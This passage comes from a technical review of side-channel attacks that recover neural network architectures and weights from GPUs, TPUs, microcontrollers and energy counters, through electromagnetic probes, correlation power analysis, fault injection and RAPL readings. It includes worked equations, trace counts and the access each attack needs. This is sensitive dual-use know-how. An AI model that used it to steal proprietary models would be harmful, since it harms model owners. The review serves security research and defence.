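rounded down. Suppose a layer has an input 56 wide, padding of 1 and a stride of 1, and the first estimates are a filter width of 4 and an output width of 55.6. A width of 4 is not allowed. A filter width of 3 gives an output of 56 and a total squared error of 1 + 0.16 = 1.16, while a width of 5 gives an output of 54 and an error of 1 + 2.56 = 3.56. The method would choose 3.

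Maia and colleagues trained seven reconstructed networks on the CIFAR-10 images. For signals from the Titan V, six of the seven, including ResNet-101, came within one percentage point of the original's accuracy. The copy of AlexNet scored more than three points higher than the original on all four GPUs they tried, so its architecture probably wasn't identical. Images altered using the copies fooled the target networks 84 to 99 per cent of the time for ResNets and 55 to 77 per cent for VGG networks.

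The attack works best if the attacker has the same model of GPU as the target. Training on one GTX-1080 and attacking another worked nearly as well as using a single card for both. When the training data left out the target's GPU, label accuracy ranged from 61 to 94 per cent and was highest when the data included a similar card. Background programs on the GPU also reduce accuracy, which fell below 50 per cent once they used nearly half of the GPU's capacity.

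The sensor shows the order of the steps but not where each step's output goes. Maia and colleagues assume that most steps feed directly into the next one, so the method can't handle networks with complicated branches.

More recent work has greatly increased the range. *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents ModelSpy, which recovers a network's architecture from a GPU's electromagnetic emissions at a distance of several metres, even through walls. Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna* reports up to 97.6 per cent accuracy on the layer structure. The attacker must be near the machine but doesn't have to open it or enter the room.

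### Testing every possible layer on the same chip

A classifier trained in advance has trouble with unfamiliar networks, because a layer's trace depends on the layers before it. Two pooling layers with identical settings produce different traces if one follows a layer with 8 filters and the other a layer with 32, since the second processes four times as much data. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a classifier covering about 5,000 possible first layers would need about 25 million categories for the second layer.

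Their attack avoids this problem by recording its reference traces during the attack, one layer at a time. The target is Google's Edge TPU, a small chip that runs neural networks inside devices. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker holds an electromagnetic probe over the chip and records the target model's trace.
2. The attacker runs every candidate for the first layer on the chip and records a trace of each.
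3. The attacker slides each candidate's trace along the target's and calculates how closely they match. The best match gives the layer's settings and its starting point.
4. The attacker keeps that layer fixed and repeats the search for the next one, until no layers remain in the trace.

Because the earlier layers are already correct, each new candidate receives an input of the right size, so the search stays at 5,528 candidates per layer instead of multiplying with each added layer. Of these, 5,000 are fully connected layers, covering every combination of up to 1,000 neurons and five activation functions.

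Each layer takes about three hours, so MobileNet V1, with 28 layers, would take three and a half days, and EfficientDet-Lite0, with 242, would take about a month.

Kurian and colleagues tested 18 models made for the Edge TPU and recovered an average of 99.91 per cent of their structural hyperparameters. They recovered 14 of the models without error, and the mistakes in the other four were small. In MobileNet V2, for example, they identified a layer of 965 neurons as having 963.

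These scores leave out an important part of the architecture. All but one of the 18 models contain layers that combine the outputs of two earlier layers, by adding them or joining them end to end. The trace reveals these layers, and one input to each comes from the layer just before it, but the trace doesn't show where the other input comes from. Kurian and colleagues assumed that the attacker would guess the source correctly.

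They also proposed testing for additions by setting the weights of both input layers to zero, which reduces the work of the addition and weakens its signal. This worked in their own models, but an attacker would need a way to change a real target's weights, such as a fault attack, which they did not attempt. The test fails for layers that join their inputs, because joining takes the same work whatever the values.

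TPUXtract also requires extensive access. The researchers removed the chip's fan and heat sink, scanned its surface for the best probe position, and loaded thousands of their own models onto the device, so the attack suits someone who owns the device. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025), a later paper by the same group on defending the Edge TPU, protects only the parameters and assumes the attacker knows the architecture.

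### How conventional the target has to be

Horváth and colleagues found that all the architecture attacks in their review assume a common design. Five of the 12 attacks that target only the architecture work by ranking known candidates. Like the cache attack that chose from 13 networks, these five cannot identify a network that isn't on their list of candidates.

Maia and colleagues relied less on familiar designs, since many of their test networks were random. But those networks still consisted of standard layers, and the rule that filter widths are odd would exclude the 3×4 and 1×4 filters.

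TPUXtract needs no training on whole networks, so it can recover combinations that nobody has used before. However, it can only recover layers whose settings are on its list of candidates. Filters are square and between 2 and 7 wide, strides are 1 or 2, and the number of filters is a power of two from 8 to 2,048. The attack would miss a layer with 100 filters unless the attacker added that option, and each addition makes the search longer. A new type of layer would be harder to add, because the attacker would have to know of it before recording a reference trace.

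The published results show that an attacker can recover new arrangements of familiar parts, but they are weaker evidence that an attacker can recover unconventional architectures.

### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, are stacks of nearly identical blocks. Each block contains several attention heads, which calculate how strongly each part of the input should influence the others. The order of the layers is largely standard, so an attacker mainly wants the number of blocks, the number of heads and their sizes.

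In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) tried to infer the first two from an Nvidia GPU's own power and temperature readings, which ordinary programs could request without a probe. They took about seven readings a second, too few to follow individual layers, but the readings still showed that larger models drew more power and heated the GPU faster. Translation models also left a distinctive pattern. Their encoder reads the whole sentence at once, and their decoder then produces the translation word by word. The decoder has more text to process after each word, so the power readings rose in steps.

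The researchers recorded eight public language models for two minutes at a time and trained classifiers on the recordings. The classifiers identified a model's family correctly 89 per cent of the time on average. Half the models belonged to the T5 family, so always guessing T5 would have been right 50 per cent of the time. Accuracy stayed at about 89 per cent while another program ran on the GPU.

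Within a family, the classifiers identified the number of heads or blocks with 100 per cent accuracy, but they chose between only four models for T5 and two for Meta's family. The test recordings also came from the same models as the training recordings. Energon therefore recognises known transformers and would give a wrong answer for a model with an unfamiliar number of blocks.

Recognizing the architecture may be enough if the target is an adapted public model. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) assume such a target and an attacker who has already identified its architecture. They focus on the weights, but they also recorded the emissions of a consumer GPU running Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model. The trace reflected two features of the workload rather than the architecture. It showed how many tokens (pieces of text) the model had generated, because each token requires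 one complete run through the network, and larger batches made each run longer.

*Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) also focuses on recovering text, both users' prompts and the model's output. For transformers, researchers have so far shown much more about recognising a known model and observing its use than about measuring the layers of an unfamiliar one.

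## Recovering weights from power and electromagnetic signals

A power trace plainly shows how much work a layer does, but a weight affects the trace only through the bits that the chip handles, and noise usually hides this effect in a single recording. An attacker can recover the weight by recording many runs with different known inputs and finding the value that best explains how the signal varies. This method, called correlation power analysis (CPA), also works on electromagnetic signals.

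Unlike the Hermes attack, CPA can work even when bus traffic is encrypted, because the chip must decrypt the weights to use them. The attacker needs to know the network's architecture, perhaps from an earlier side-channel attack, and the inputs for each run.

### Testing a guess by correlation

The attacker takes one weight and lists its possible values. For each value, they calculate the number that the chip would have produced from each input, then use a leakage model to predict the signal. The predictions for the right value should rise and fall with the measurements. The usual test is the Pearson correlation:

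r = Σ(p_i − p̄)(t_i − t̄) / √( Σ(p_i − p̄)² × Σ(t_i − t̄)² )

Here p_i is the predicted signal for input i, t_i is the measured signal, and p̄ and t̄ are their averages. An r of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no linear relationship. Multiplying the signal by a positive number or adding a constant leaves r unchanged, so the attacker needn't know how much power one bit uses.

A common leakage model is the Hamming weight, the number of 1s in a binary number. The number 6 is 110 in binary, so its Hamming weight is 2. *CSI Neural Network* explains that the model suits microcontrollers, the small processors in appliances and sensors. The wires that carry data inside such a chip reset to zero before every instruction, so a number with more 1s takes more power to transmit.

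Suppose a chip multiplies the inputs 1 to 5 by a secret weight of 3. The products are 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15, with Hamming weights of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 4. Without noise, the measurements follow the same pattern. The table compares these measurements with the predictions for several guesses of the secret weight.

| Guess | Products | Predicted Hamming weights | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 1, 2, 1, 2 | 0.61 |
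| 2 | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 1, 1, 2, 1, 2 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 | 2, 2, 4, 2, 3 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 6, 12, 18, 24, 30 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 4 | 1 |

The correct guess scores 1. Guesses 1 and 2 both score 0.61, and more inputs would not separate them, because doubling a binary number shifts its digits one place to the left without changing the number of 1s. For the same reason, 6 always scores the same as 3.

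### Following the running total

A neuron adds up many products, but a processor usually adds only one or a few at a time. The attacker can therefore target the running total, or partial sum, after each weight:

s_j = s_(j−1) + w_j × x_j

Here x_j is a known input and w_j is the weight the attacker wants. If the attacker has already recovered the earlier weights, they can calculate s_(j−1), which leaves w_j as the only unknown. After recovering w_j, they move on to the next weight.

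Under the Hamming-weight model, the predicted signal is the number of 1s in s_j. Under the Hamming-distance model, it is the number of bits that change when s_j replaces s_(j−1) in a register, a small store inside the processor. When 8 (1000) replaces 7 (0111), all four bits change, so the Hamming distance is 4, although the Hamming weight of 8 is 1.

The earlier total helps to break ties between guesses. If the total is 1 before the chip adds each product from the example, the new totals are 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16, and their Hamming distances from 1 are 2, 2, 3, 2 and 2. A guess of 6 now predicts distances of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 4, which gives a correlation of −0.25, while a guess of 3 still gives 1. Guesses of 1 and 2 now have different correlations too, 0.13 and 0.61.

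An attacker recovering the first weight in each sum has no earlier total to use. In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues recommend guessing the first two weights together, which takes more computation but gives a more reliable answer.

### Small networks on microcontrollers

*CSI NN* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2019) applied correlation power analysis (CPA) to neural networks on microcontrollers. The attack used an electromagnetic probe on an 8-bit chip found on Arduino boards and a more modern 32-bit ARM chip. Both chips compute neurons one after another, so each multiplication appears at a separate point in the trace.

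The networks used 32-bit floating-point weights, so each weight had over four billion candidates. The researchers cut this to about 1,000 by assuming that weights lie between −5 and 5 and searching in steps of 0.01. The 8-bit chip also stores each number as four separate bytes, which the attacker can test one at a time using the same traces.

In *SCA Strikes Back*, a later summary of the work, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues report that about 200 traces were enough to identify a weight. The ARM chip needed twice as many measurements as the 8-bit chip, but collecting them took less than a minute longer.

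In one test, the attack returned 0.890625 for a weight of 0.89. An error that small hardly affects a neural network.

CPA also helped find the boundaries between layers. The attacker tries to predict a neuron's signal from the network's inputs, then from the outputs of the neurons already recovered. If those neurons' outputs give the higher correlation, the neuron belongs to the next layer.

In CSI NN, Batina and colleagues recovered all the layers of two networks on the ARM chip. The copy of a network with layers of 50, 30, 20 and 50 neurons was 60.87 per cent accurate, compared with 60.90 per cent for the original. The copy of a small convolutional network was 78.11 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 78.47 per cent for the original. Both are working copies of complete networks, although Oliynyk and colleagues give CSI NN only a partial mark for recovering parameters in their survey.

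Other researchers applied CPA to FPGAs. It works especially well on binary networks, whose weights have only two possible values. The best such attack in the review by Horváth and colleagues recovered every weight. However, most of the parameter attacks in the review were tested on only the nine weights of a single 3×3 filter.

### Millions of traces from an embedded GPU

GPUs are harder targets, partly because the timing of each calculation varies from run to run. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) presented the first physical side-channel attack to recover weights from a GPU. They attacked two small Nvidia computers, the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano, which run networks inside devices such as robots and cameras. Their main target was EfficientNet-B0, an image-recognition network.

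To predict partial sums, the attacker has to know the order in which the GPU adds the products. Nvidia doesn't publish the source code that does this addition, so the researchers disassembled the compiled programs and worked out the order from the instructions.

The researchers also had to find the moment when each weight affected the signal. On an identical computer under their control, they recorded many runs with a weight fixed and many with it changed at random. Points where the two sets of traces differed by more than chance were candidates for that moment. The same test helped them position the probe. On the Jetson Nano, a gap between two capacitors in the power supply worked well and was easier to use than the surface of the chip.

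| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Format of weights | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer |
| Layers attacked | 2 | 1 |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |
| Most traces needed | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time to record traces | 10 days | 1 day |

After recording the traces, the researchers spent another day or two aligning them. The analysis then took about six minutes for each 16-bit weight and five for each 8-bit weight. At that rate, a million 16-bit weights would take more than 11 years on one machine, although an attacker could divide the work among many machines. The attacker can reuse the same traces for every weight, so a larger network mainly adds analysis time.

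Another difficulty with the Orin Nano is that one of its instructions multiplies four pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds the results, so the sum can depend on four weights at once. That gives 2^32 possible combinations, about 4.3 billion, instead of 256. The convolutional layer in the experiment avoided this problem because it used one-channel images. In a test on a fully connected layer, the researchers set three of the four inputs to zero so that only one weight affected the result.

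An attacker can't set the inputs to later layers directly, because earlier layers produce them. The attacker would have to find images that produce zeros in the right places. Horvath and colleagues suggested ways to do this but did not get past the first layer on the Orin Nano.

The experiments also used random weights instead of trained ones, which turned out to matter.

### Recovering a layer from Tensor Cores

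BarraCUDA targeted the GPU's general-purpose cores. Large networks rely more on Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply small matrices in a single instruction. In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues attacked the Tensor Cores of a Jetson Orin Nano and recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network, but did not recover the second layer.

The attack uses more of the information in each trace than BarraCUDA did. A GPU runs calculations in groups of 32 threads called warps. In this network, a warp multiplied each weight by 16 different inputs at once, so the researchers predicted the total number of bit changes across all 16 results. BarraCUDA had predicted the bit changes for only one result and treated the rest as noise.

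A convolutional layer also reuses the same weight when the filter moves to another part of the image. The attacker can combine the signals from two or three of these uses and compare the result with a combined prediction.

Horvath and colleagues give two different averages for the warp method, 300,000 and 100,000 traces. Combining three signals reduced the number needed for one weight to about 10,000. They contrast this with the "millions of traces" that BarraCUDA needed. However, BarraCUDA's average for 8-bit weights on the same type of computer was 300,000, so the typical improvement may be smaller than this comparison suggests. But the new attack faced harder conditions, because the GPU ran at a higher speed and Tensor Cores do more work in parallel.

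The attack on Tensor Cores depends on choosing the inputs. Each first-layer result combined four weights, so the researchers again set three inputs to zero to isolate one weight. Without this control, they would have to guess all four weights together and would probably need more traces. The method therefore suits a device whose owner can feed it any input, and it is most practical on the first layer.

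### Weak leakage a metre away

The second experiment in *Kraken* tested whether an antenna could pick up any information about a model's weights from 100 cm away, through a sheet of glass. The model was Llama 3.2 1B, running on an RTX 4090 GPU.

The experiment targeted one weight from each of three matrices in the model's first layer, on the assumption that the attacker already knew the seven weights before each target. This left 5,106 candidates for each target weight. The experiment used 2 million traces, made up of 500 recordings for each of 4,000 different inputs, and the recordings for each input were averaged.

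The correct value ranked first in one matrix, but 4 wrong values scored higher in another and 11 in the third. The signal therefore contained some information about the weights, but not enough to identify all three. Results were better from 1 million traces recorded with the antenna at 25 cm and no glass.

A real attacker would not know the other seven weights. Horvath and colleagues describe a method that treats the combined contribution of those weights as one unknown 32-bit number, which would leave about 22 trillion possibilities for each target weight. The attacker must also hold that contribution fixed while changing the target's input, which is difficult with a language model because it converts each piece of text into a predetermined list of numbers. The researchers conclude that recovery at this distance isn't yet practical.

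The attacker may not need every weight if the target is an adapted public model. LoRA, a popular way of adapting language models, changes only a small part of the weights, but even this part can contain far more than the three weights in the experiment.

### What perfect measurements would reveal

Most of these attacks recovered weights from only the first layer or two. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same approach could recover a complete trained network. The team includes three of the researchers behind BarraCUDA and Kraken.

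The simulated attacker has noise-free measurements of the Hamming weight or Hamming distance of every partial sum that the attack uses. The attacker knows the architecture and recovers the weights in order, using earlier results to calculate each new partial sum. The networks use 16-bit floating-point numbers, as many GPUs do.

| Target | Layers attacked | Secret values | Traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
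| AES cipher | 1 | 16 | Fewer than 10 |
| Small image classifier | 8 | About 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | About 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | About 11 million | 200,000 were not enough |

The AES figure is for recovering the exact key, while the others are for the easier goal of making a copy as accurate as the original. Recovering every weight of the small classifier exactly took more than 150,000 traces.

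Depth matters much more than size in these results. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar numbers of weights, but ResNet-18 has almost twice as many layers. In VGG-11, about 500 traces were enough to approximate the second layer well, compared with 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth.

The attempt on ResNet-18 failed in the next-to-last layer. It used about 2,400 GPU hours, which would cost more than $5,000 to rent. Qaiss and colleagues doubt that their techniques would scale to recent language models, which are much deeper.

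### Rounding and missing signs

Some weights are hard to recover because 16-bit floating-point numbers have limited precision, and the gaps between possible values grow as the numbers get larger. Neighbouring values are about 0.0005 apart between 0.5 and 1, and about 0.0078 apart between 8 and 16.

Suppose the running total is 8 and the next input is 1. A weight of 0.5 brings the total to 8.5. The next possible weight, about 0.5005, should give 8.5005, but the chip rounds this to 8.5 as well, so the two weights produce identical signals for that input. To distinguish them, the attacker needs an input for which the totals differ, and there may be few such inputs.

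Two different weights give the same total more often as the total grows. Qaiss and colleagues compared each correct weight with its nearest neighbour. The two gave the same total on about half the inputs for the second weight in a filter, and almost every time for weights near the end of a long sum. Different totals can also have the same Hamming weight, which is the number of 1s. The Hamming distance produces fewer of these ties, so it needed fewer traces.

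The doubling problem from the earlier example also occurs with floating-point numbers, because doubling one changes only its exponent, the part that sets its scale. For the first weight in a sum, the Hamming weights for two candidates, one double the other, differed by 0 or 1 in at least 98 per cent of cases. An attacker with perfect measurements can use this small variation to tell the candidates apart, but noise would hide it.

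The signs of a neuron's weights can also be ambiguous. ReLU never produces a negative number, so the next layer may receive only zeros and positive inputs. If the attacker's guess reverses the sign of every weight in a neuron, the partial sums keep the same size and only their sign bits change. Every Hamming weight then shifts by 1 in the same direction, except for sums of exactly zero, and a constant shift does not affect correlation. Under the Hamming-distance model, the sign bits usually cancel out. For VGG-11 and ResNet-18, the researchers resolved the ambiguity by trying to recover the next layer, since a wrong sign makes that layer's weights fit the traces badly.

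Integer arithmetic does not round a running total in this way, so the 8-bit networks in BarraCUDA and Kraken avoid the problem. Qaiss and colleagues suggest that integer networks may be easier to attack but did not test any.

### Too little variety in deep layers

CPA compares how the signal changes from one input to the next, so it needs varied values. A cipher provides them by scrambling its data. An image classifier gradually discards detail until only a few category scores remain, and ReLU turns many of the intermediate values into zeros. The inputs to a deep layer may therefore take only a few different values, even across thousands of images, and a weight whose input is always zero leaves no signal.

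Real photographs produced fewer errors than random pixels in nearly every layer of the small classifier, and the gap was widest in the deep layers. An attacker who knows what kind of data the model normally processes therefore has an advantage.

Untrained networks are a poor test of the attack. With random weights between −5 and 5, as in BarraCUDA, the values exceeded the 16-bit limit by the fourth convolutional layer. With PyTorch's standard starting weights, the values shrank towards zero. In both cases the attack got every weight wrong from the fourth or fifth convolutional layer onwards, but it got much further on the trained network.

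Qaiss and colleagues partly remedied this by choosing, for each weight, the position in the image where the filter's input varied most. Earlier simulations had used one fixed position. With the new choice, the attack copied VGG-11 with its original accuracy, whereas with the fixed position it failed even with 40,000 traces.

### Whether errors accumulate

An attacker who gets one weight wrong will use the wrong partial sum when recovering the next weight. Horváth and colleagues argue in their review that such errors accumulate from layer to layer. If each output of the first layer has a random error with variance σ², a value in the second layer that depends on 27 of those outputs has an error with variance of about 27σ².

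One test of how weight errors affect accuracy added random noise to the weights of trained networks. MobileNet, a compact image classifier, was especially sensitive. It stayed above 77.8 per cent accuracy only when the correlation between its altered and original weights was at least 0.9994.

Qaiss and colleagues got a different result when they traced the errors from their own attack. They changed one weight by the smallest possible amount, and within a few additions more than 80 per cent of the later totals were the same as before. Rounding, which makes neighbouring weights hard to distinguish, also removes the effect of choosing the wrong one. ReLU removes more errors because it turns the right and wrong values into zero when both are negative. Convolutions and pooling increase errors because one wrong input can affect their output.

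The two results may differ because their errors differed in size. With perfect measurements, the attacker mostly has to choose between neighbouring values, whereas the noise in the review affected every weight and could be much larger. A real attacker's measurements are noisy, so accumulating errors could still be a serious problem.

### Why approximate copies are easier

A thief who only wants a working model can accept most of these small errors. The copy of the small classifier recovered from 5,000 noise-free traces matched the original's accuracy of 84.45 per cent, although many of its weights were slightly wrong. Under the Hamming-weight model, the attack needed 20,000 traces to produce a similar copy. Images altered using either copy fooled the original about as often as images altered using an exact replica.

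Wrong signs do more damage. In two of the tests, the attack reversed the signs of all the final-layer weights for one category, so the copy consistently misclassified that category. The attacker can find this fault with a few labelled images and correct it by flipping the signs back.

An incomplete attack can still save the attacker some work. The attacker can tell where recovery starts to fail because the best guess no longer scores much higher than the others. They can then keep the layers before that point and train the rest on their own images. Qaiss and colleagues found that recovering more layers substantially reduced the number of training images needed and made the copy more useful for fooling the target.

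### Adding realistic noise

Noise sharply increases the number of traces needed to make even an approximate copy. The simulated signal cannot exceed 16, because each number has 16 bits. When Qaiss and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 4, copying the small classifier took about 200,000 traces instead of 5,000. At a standard deviation of 8 it took about 400,000, and at 16 even 800,000 were not enough.

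To estimate the noise in a real attack, they simulated BarraCUDA and adjusted the noise until the results resembled the physical experiment's. The best match was a noise level of 850, more than 50 times the strongest possible signal. They then repeated the attack on a trained version of EfficientNet-B0, using ordinary images. The table gives the share of weights recovered exactly from 12.24 million traces.

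| Simulated attack | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, with the correct earlier values supplied | 85.8% | 76.4% |
| Trained weights, with the attacker's own earlier results | 33.9% | 1.7% |

According to Qaiss and colleagues, supplying the correct earlier values follows BarraCUDA's approach and prevents one mistake from affecting the next weight. A real attacker wouldn't have these values. Under more realistic conditions, the attack failed to recover even the first layer with more than ten million traces, and it found only five of the 288 weights in the second layer.

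The comparison changes the weights, the images and the treatment of errors together, so it doesn't show which change matters most. The noise estimate comes from only one physical setup. Kraken recovered a complete first layer with far fewer traces, helped by chosen inputs and 8-bit integers. Better equipment could therefore improve on the noisy results, but the noise-free simulation suggests that present methods would still fail to recover a deep 16-bit network.

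### Injecting faults into retrained layers

An attacker who can disturb the chip may be able to avoid correlation. *SNIFF*, the sign-flipping attack by Breier and colleagues, recovers only the layers that an owner has retrained. If the original model is public, the attacker can use its unchanged layers to calculate the inputs to the retrained ones.

Suppose the network's final layer is the retrained one, and one of its neurons produces the score

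z = w × x + r

where x is a known input, w is the secret weight and r is the rest of the sum. The attacker runs the model once normally and once with a fault that reverses the sign of w × x. The second score is z′ = −w × x + r. Subtracting the two scores removes r:

w = (z − z′) / 2x

If x is 4 and the fault lowers the score from 7 to 1, the weight is 6 / 8 = 0.75. This weight is exact if the scores are exact. Many classifiers return probabilities instead of scores, but the attacker can still measure the change because the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities equals the difference between their scores.

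Each fault has to reverse one particular sign without disturbing anything else, which requires very precise timing. Each fault also yields only one weight, so recovering a final layer with 512 inputs and ten outputs takes 5,120 faults. The calculation fails when x is zero or when the service returns only the name of the winning category. A network trained from scratch is a much harder target. The attacker knows the inputs to its first layer, but the effect of a fault there passes through many unknown weights before it reaches the output.

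## Physical signals that software can read

Some power attacks need no probe, because many processors report their own energy use to software, and some chips let a customer build a voltage sensor from the chip's own circuits. The signal is physical but the attacker only runs code, so these attacks don't fit neatly into either of the survey's two classes. *DeepSteal*, which uses rowhammer from an ordinary program, is hard to classify for the same reason.

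### Energy counters and PLATYPUS

Intel processors track their energy use and adjust their speed to stay within heat and power limits. This feature, called Running Average Power Limit (RAPL), keeps running totals of the energy used by the whole processor, its cores and main memory. A program can read a total twice and subtract to find the energy used in between. Linux used to offer these totals as files that any user's program could read.

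In *PLATYPUS*, Lipp, Kogler and colleagues found that the total for the cores updated every 50 microseconds and the other totals every millisecond. By repeating an instruction thousands of times, they could tell many instructions apart by their energy use. They could also tell whether the numbers an instruction handled contained many 1s or few, which is the kind of leakage that CPA depends on.

They used CPA to recover keys for the AES cipher from an SGX enclave, a protected region of memory that even the operating system can't read. Each measurement covered the encryption of 256 megabytes of data under one key. With little background noise, 2 million measurements over 26 hours gave the whole key. Under more realistic conditions, 16 million measurements over 277 hours gave 12 of the key's 16 bytes, and the other 4 could be found by trying every combination.

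When the findings became public in November 2020, a Linux update stopped ordinary users from reading the counters. An administrator could still read them, so Intel also updated the processors' internal code. According to eeNews Europe's *Tool attacks Intel chips via power meter*, processors on machines that use SGX now report energy use estimated from a model instead of measured. *Uncovering Software-Based Power Side-Channel Attacks on Apple M1/M2 Systems* (2023) describes this defence as a filter that adds random noise to the readings. It also reports that AMD restricted access to its counters, and that Apple's M1 and M2 chips have a similar leak.

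When a processor estimates its energy use instead of measuring it, the readings may hide the values a program handles but still reveal the work it does. Intel's older Ivy Bridge processors always estimated their energy use, and on one of these Lipp and colleagues could distinguish instructions but not data. A network's layers differ in their instructions and running time, so estimated readings might reveal its architecture.

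### DeepTheft: reading layers from an energy counter

Gao, Qiu and colleagues (2023) found in *DeepTheft* that a program inside a container could still read the counters after the Linux update. A container is an isolated environment that shares its operating system with others on the same machine. The researchers used the then-current version of Docker, a popular container system. The attacker has one container, and the target model runs in another. The attacker needs no prior knowledge of the model and has to record only one run, which they trigger by sending the model a batch of images.

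The counter gives one reading per millisecond. In one trace, a single convolutional layer took up more than half the readings, while a fully connected layer took up only one or two. To divide a trace into layers, Gao and colleagues trained a neural network to label each reading with a layer type. The network combines a U-Net, a design for outlining objects in images, with a recurrent network, which uses the order of the readings.

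Training on individual readings would teach this network to neglect short layers, because mislabelling them costs so little. The researchers therefore added a penalty that counts layers instead of readings:

penalty = −log(P_1 × P_2 × … × P_n)

P_i is the average probability that the network gives to the correct type across the readings of layer i. Suppose a trace has 200 readings from a convolution, 10 from pooling and 2 from a fully connected layer, and the network gives the correct type a probability of 1 for the first 210 readings but only 0.1 for the last two. Those two are fewer than 1 per cent of the readings, yet they reduce the product from 1 to 0.1, as much as if all 200 convolution readings had a probability of 0.1 instead. In a test with a smaller training set, removing this penalty cut the accuracy of the layer sequence from 96.2 to 83.6 per cent.

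Further networks then infer each layer's settings. Filter width and stride have only a few likely values, so the attack picks them from a list. The number of filters has too wide a range for that. Instead, the attack estimates the layer's total computation, which the energy readings track closely, and solves

O = c × k² × f × h × w × b

for f, the number of filters. O is the number of multiplications, c the number of input channels, k the filter width, h and w the height and width of the output, and b the number of images in the batch. With 64 channels, 3×3 filters, a 56×56 output and 64 images, each filter needs about 116 million multiplications. An estimate of 14 billion in total gives 121 filters, which the attack rounds to the nearest power of two, 128.

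The researchers trained the system on 10,000 architectures and tested it on 1,152 others, using five image sizes for each. The networks had between 2 and 152 layers and came from the VGG and ResNet families or from random combinations of standard layers. The scores for settings penalise both missed and false identifications.

| What the attack recovered | Score |
|---|---|
| Layer type of each reading | 99.26% |
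| Sequence of layers | 99.75% |
| Width of convolutional filters | 99.92% |
| Number of filters | 98.93% |
| Neurons in fully connected layers | 99.10% |
| All settings, weighted average | 99.60% |

The sequence score means about one error in 400 layers. It covers the additions where shortcuts end, but not where they begin. The high scores for settings also depend on conventional designs. For example, the original AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, which the attack would round up to 128.

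The large batches, of 64 to 256 images, also helped by making each run longer. In a version of the experiment that read the processor's clock speed instead of its energy use, recording 55,760 runs took two weeks, or about 22 seconds per run. Such a network would probably process a single image in a fraction of a second, which would leave time for at most a few hundred readings across all its layers.

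The attack still worked under moderate noise. When a web server ran in a third container, the sequence score fell from 98.1 to 94.8 per cent, and combining three runs by majority vote raised it to 96.9. A program that deliberately overloaded the machine reduced the score to 46.7. A system trained on one Intel chip scored 59.8 per cent on another, but retraining it with traces of 100 networks from the new chip raised the score to 97.6.

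Evidence from commercial clouds is more limited. Gao and colleagues could read the energy counters on six of the 12 types of Amazon virtual machine they tried. On one of those six, they recorded a trace that resembled a trace of the same model on their own machine, but they did not report accuracy figures for the cloud.

Docker's security team acknowledged the gap in 2023 and planned a fix. The fix would not stop the version of the attack that reads clock speed, which needs no special privileges even outside a container. A processor changes its clock speed partly in response to its power use, and the attack achieved a sequence score of 99.04 per cent using these changes.

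*γ-Knife* (Ryu, Kim and Hur, 2024) also uses power readings that software can access. According to *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models* (2024), it recovers filter sizes, the depth of convolutional layers and the activation functions from statistical measures of the readings. Like DeepTheft, it targets the architecture, not the weights.

### Recovering weights with the same counter

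Zhang, Ding and Fei recovered model weights in *Deep-learning Model Extraction through Software-based Power Side-channel*. The target model runs in an SGX enclave on a machine whose operating system the attacker controls. The attacker knows its architecture, can send inputs and can see the outputs.

The leak comes from the code for ReLU in oneDNN, an Intel library that PyTorch and TensorFlow use. This code performs an extra multiplication when its input is negative. One ReLU is far too brief for the energy counter to register, so the attacker interrupts the enclave to make it repeat the same instructions 10 million times. A single reading was wrong 7 to 10 per cent of the time, and averaging three readings cut the error rate to 0.1 per cent.

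The attacker now knows which neurons are active for a given input. As long as that pattern stays the same, the output changes in proportion to the input. Take a network with one input and two neurons:

y = 3 × ReLU(2x − 4) + 5 × ReLU(x + 1)

At x = 1, only the second neuron is active, and y rises by 5 per unit of x. At x = 3, both neurons are active, and y rises by 11 per unit. The difference of 6 is the product of the first neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, 2 and 3.

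The attacker learns the product of the two weights but not each weight, so this method has the same limit as a query attack on a ReLU network. The energy readings save queries because they show which neuron has switched on, which a query attacker has to work out by trial and error. For a network with three hidden layers and 1,110 weights, they cut the number of queries from about 228,000 to 2,000. Copying LeNet-5, a small convolutional network with 44,426 parameters, took at most about 122,000 queries, and the copy matched the original on all 10,000 test images.

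The paper reports the number of queries but not the total time. Each reading inside the enclave covered about 1,340 joules, which a processor drawing a steady 65 watts uses in around 20 seconds. At that rate, checking all 40 hidden neurons of the smaller network three times would take about 40 minutes per query, or nearly two months for 2,000 queries.

### Power readings from a graphics card

GPUs also report their power use to software. The Energon attack by Chaudhuri and colleagues recognised known language models from about seven of these readings a second. *Deep Neural Exposure* (Arefin and Serwadda, 2021) describes an earlier experiment on image-recognition networks that took 100 readings a second with GPU-Z, a free monitoring program for Windows. GPU-Z reads several sensors on an Nvidia card, including those for the chip, its memory and its power connectors.

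The attacker is a customer who has bought a program containing a protected network and runs it on a home computer. A classifier picked the correct network from ten well-known ones 82.8 per cent of the time when the input images were varied, and 73.6 per cent of the time when they showed only cats and dogs. Random guessing would have been right 10 per cent of the time.

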